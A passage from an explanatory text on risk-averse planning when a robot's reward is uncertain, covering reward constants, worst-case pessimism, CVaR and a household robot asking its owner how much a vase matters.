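Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that risk-averse plans depend on how the features are encoded. The plans also depend on constants added to the rewards. Adding $-1{,}000$ to every state under one candidate reward does not change the behaviour that reward favours, but it makes that candidate the worst case for every plan, so the planner ignores the others. Comparing each plan with a fixed baseline under the same reward removes the constant, since it applies to both.

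A simpler version takes the lowest reward that any candidate gives each state. This keeps planning manageable but can be too pessimistic. If one candidate penalises walking on rugs and another penalises walking on tiles, the robot avoids both, even if no candidate penalises both.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) use CVaR when the environment, rather than the reward, is uncertain, and show that it guards against both a lack of knowledge and bad luck. A household robot faces both because it may not know how much the vase matters or whether it will knock the vase over. More information can remove only the lack of knowledge, so the robot could ask its owner about the vase before taking the same detour every day. If the answer were $-5$ and as reliable as four readings, the mixture's estimate would move to $-4.65$,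 and the robot would take a detour with a penalty of 3 without any special caution.
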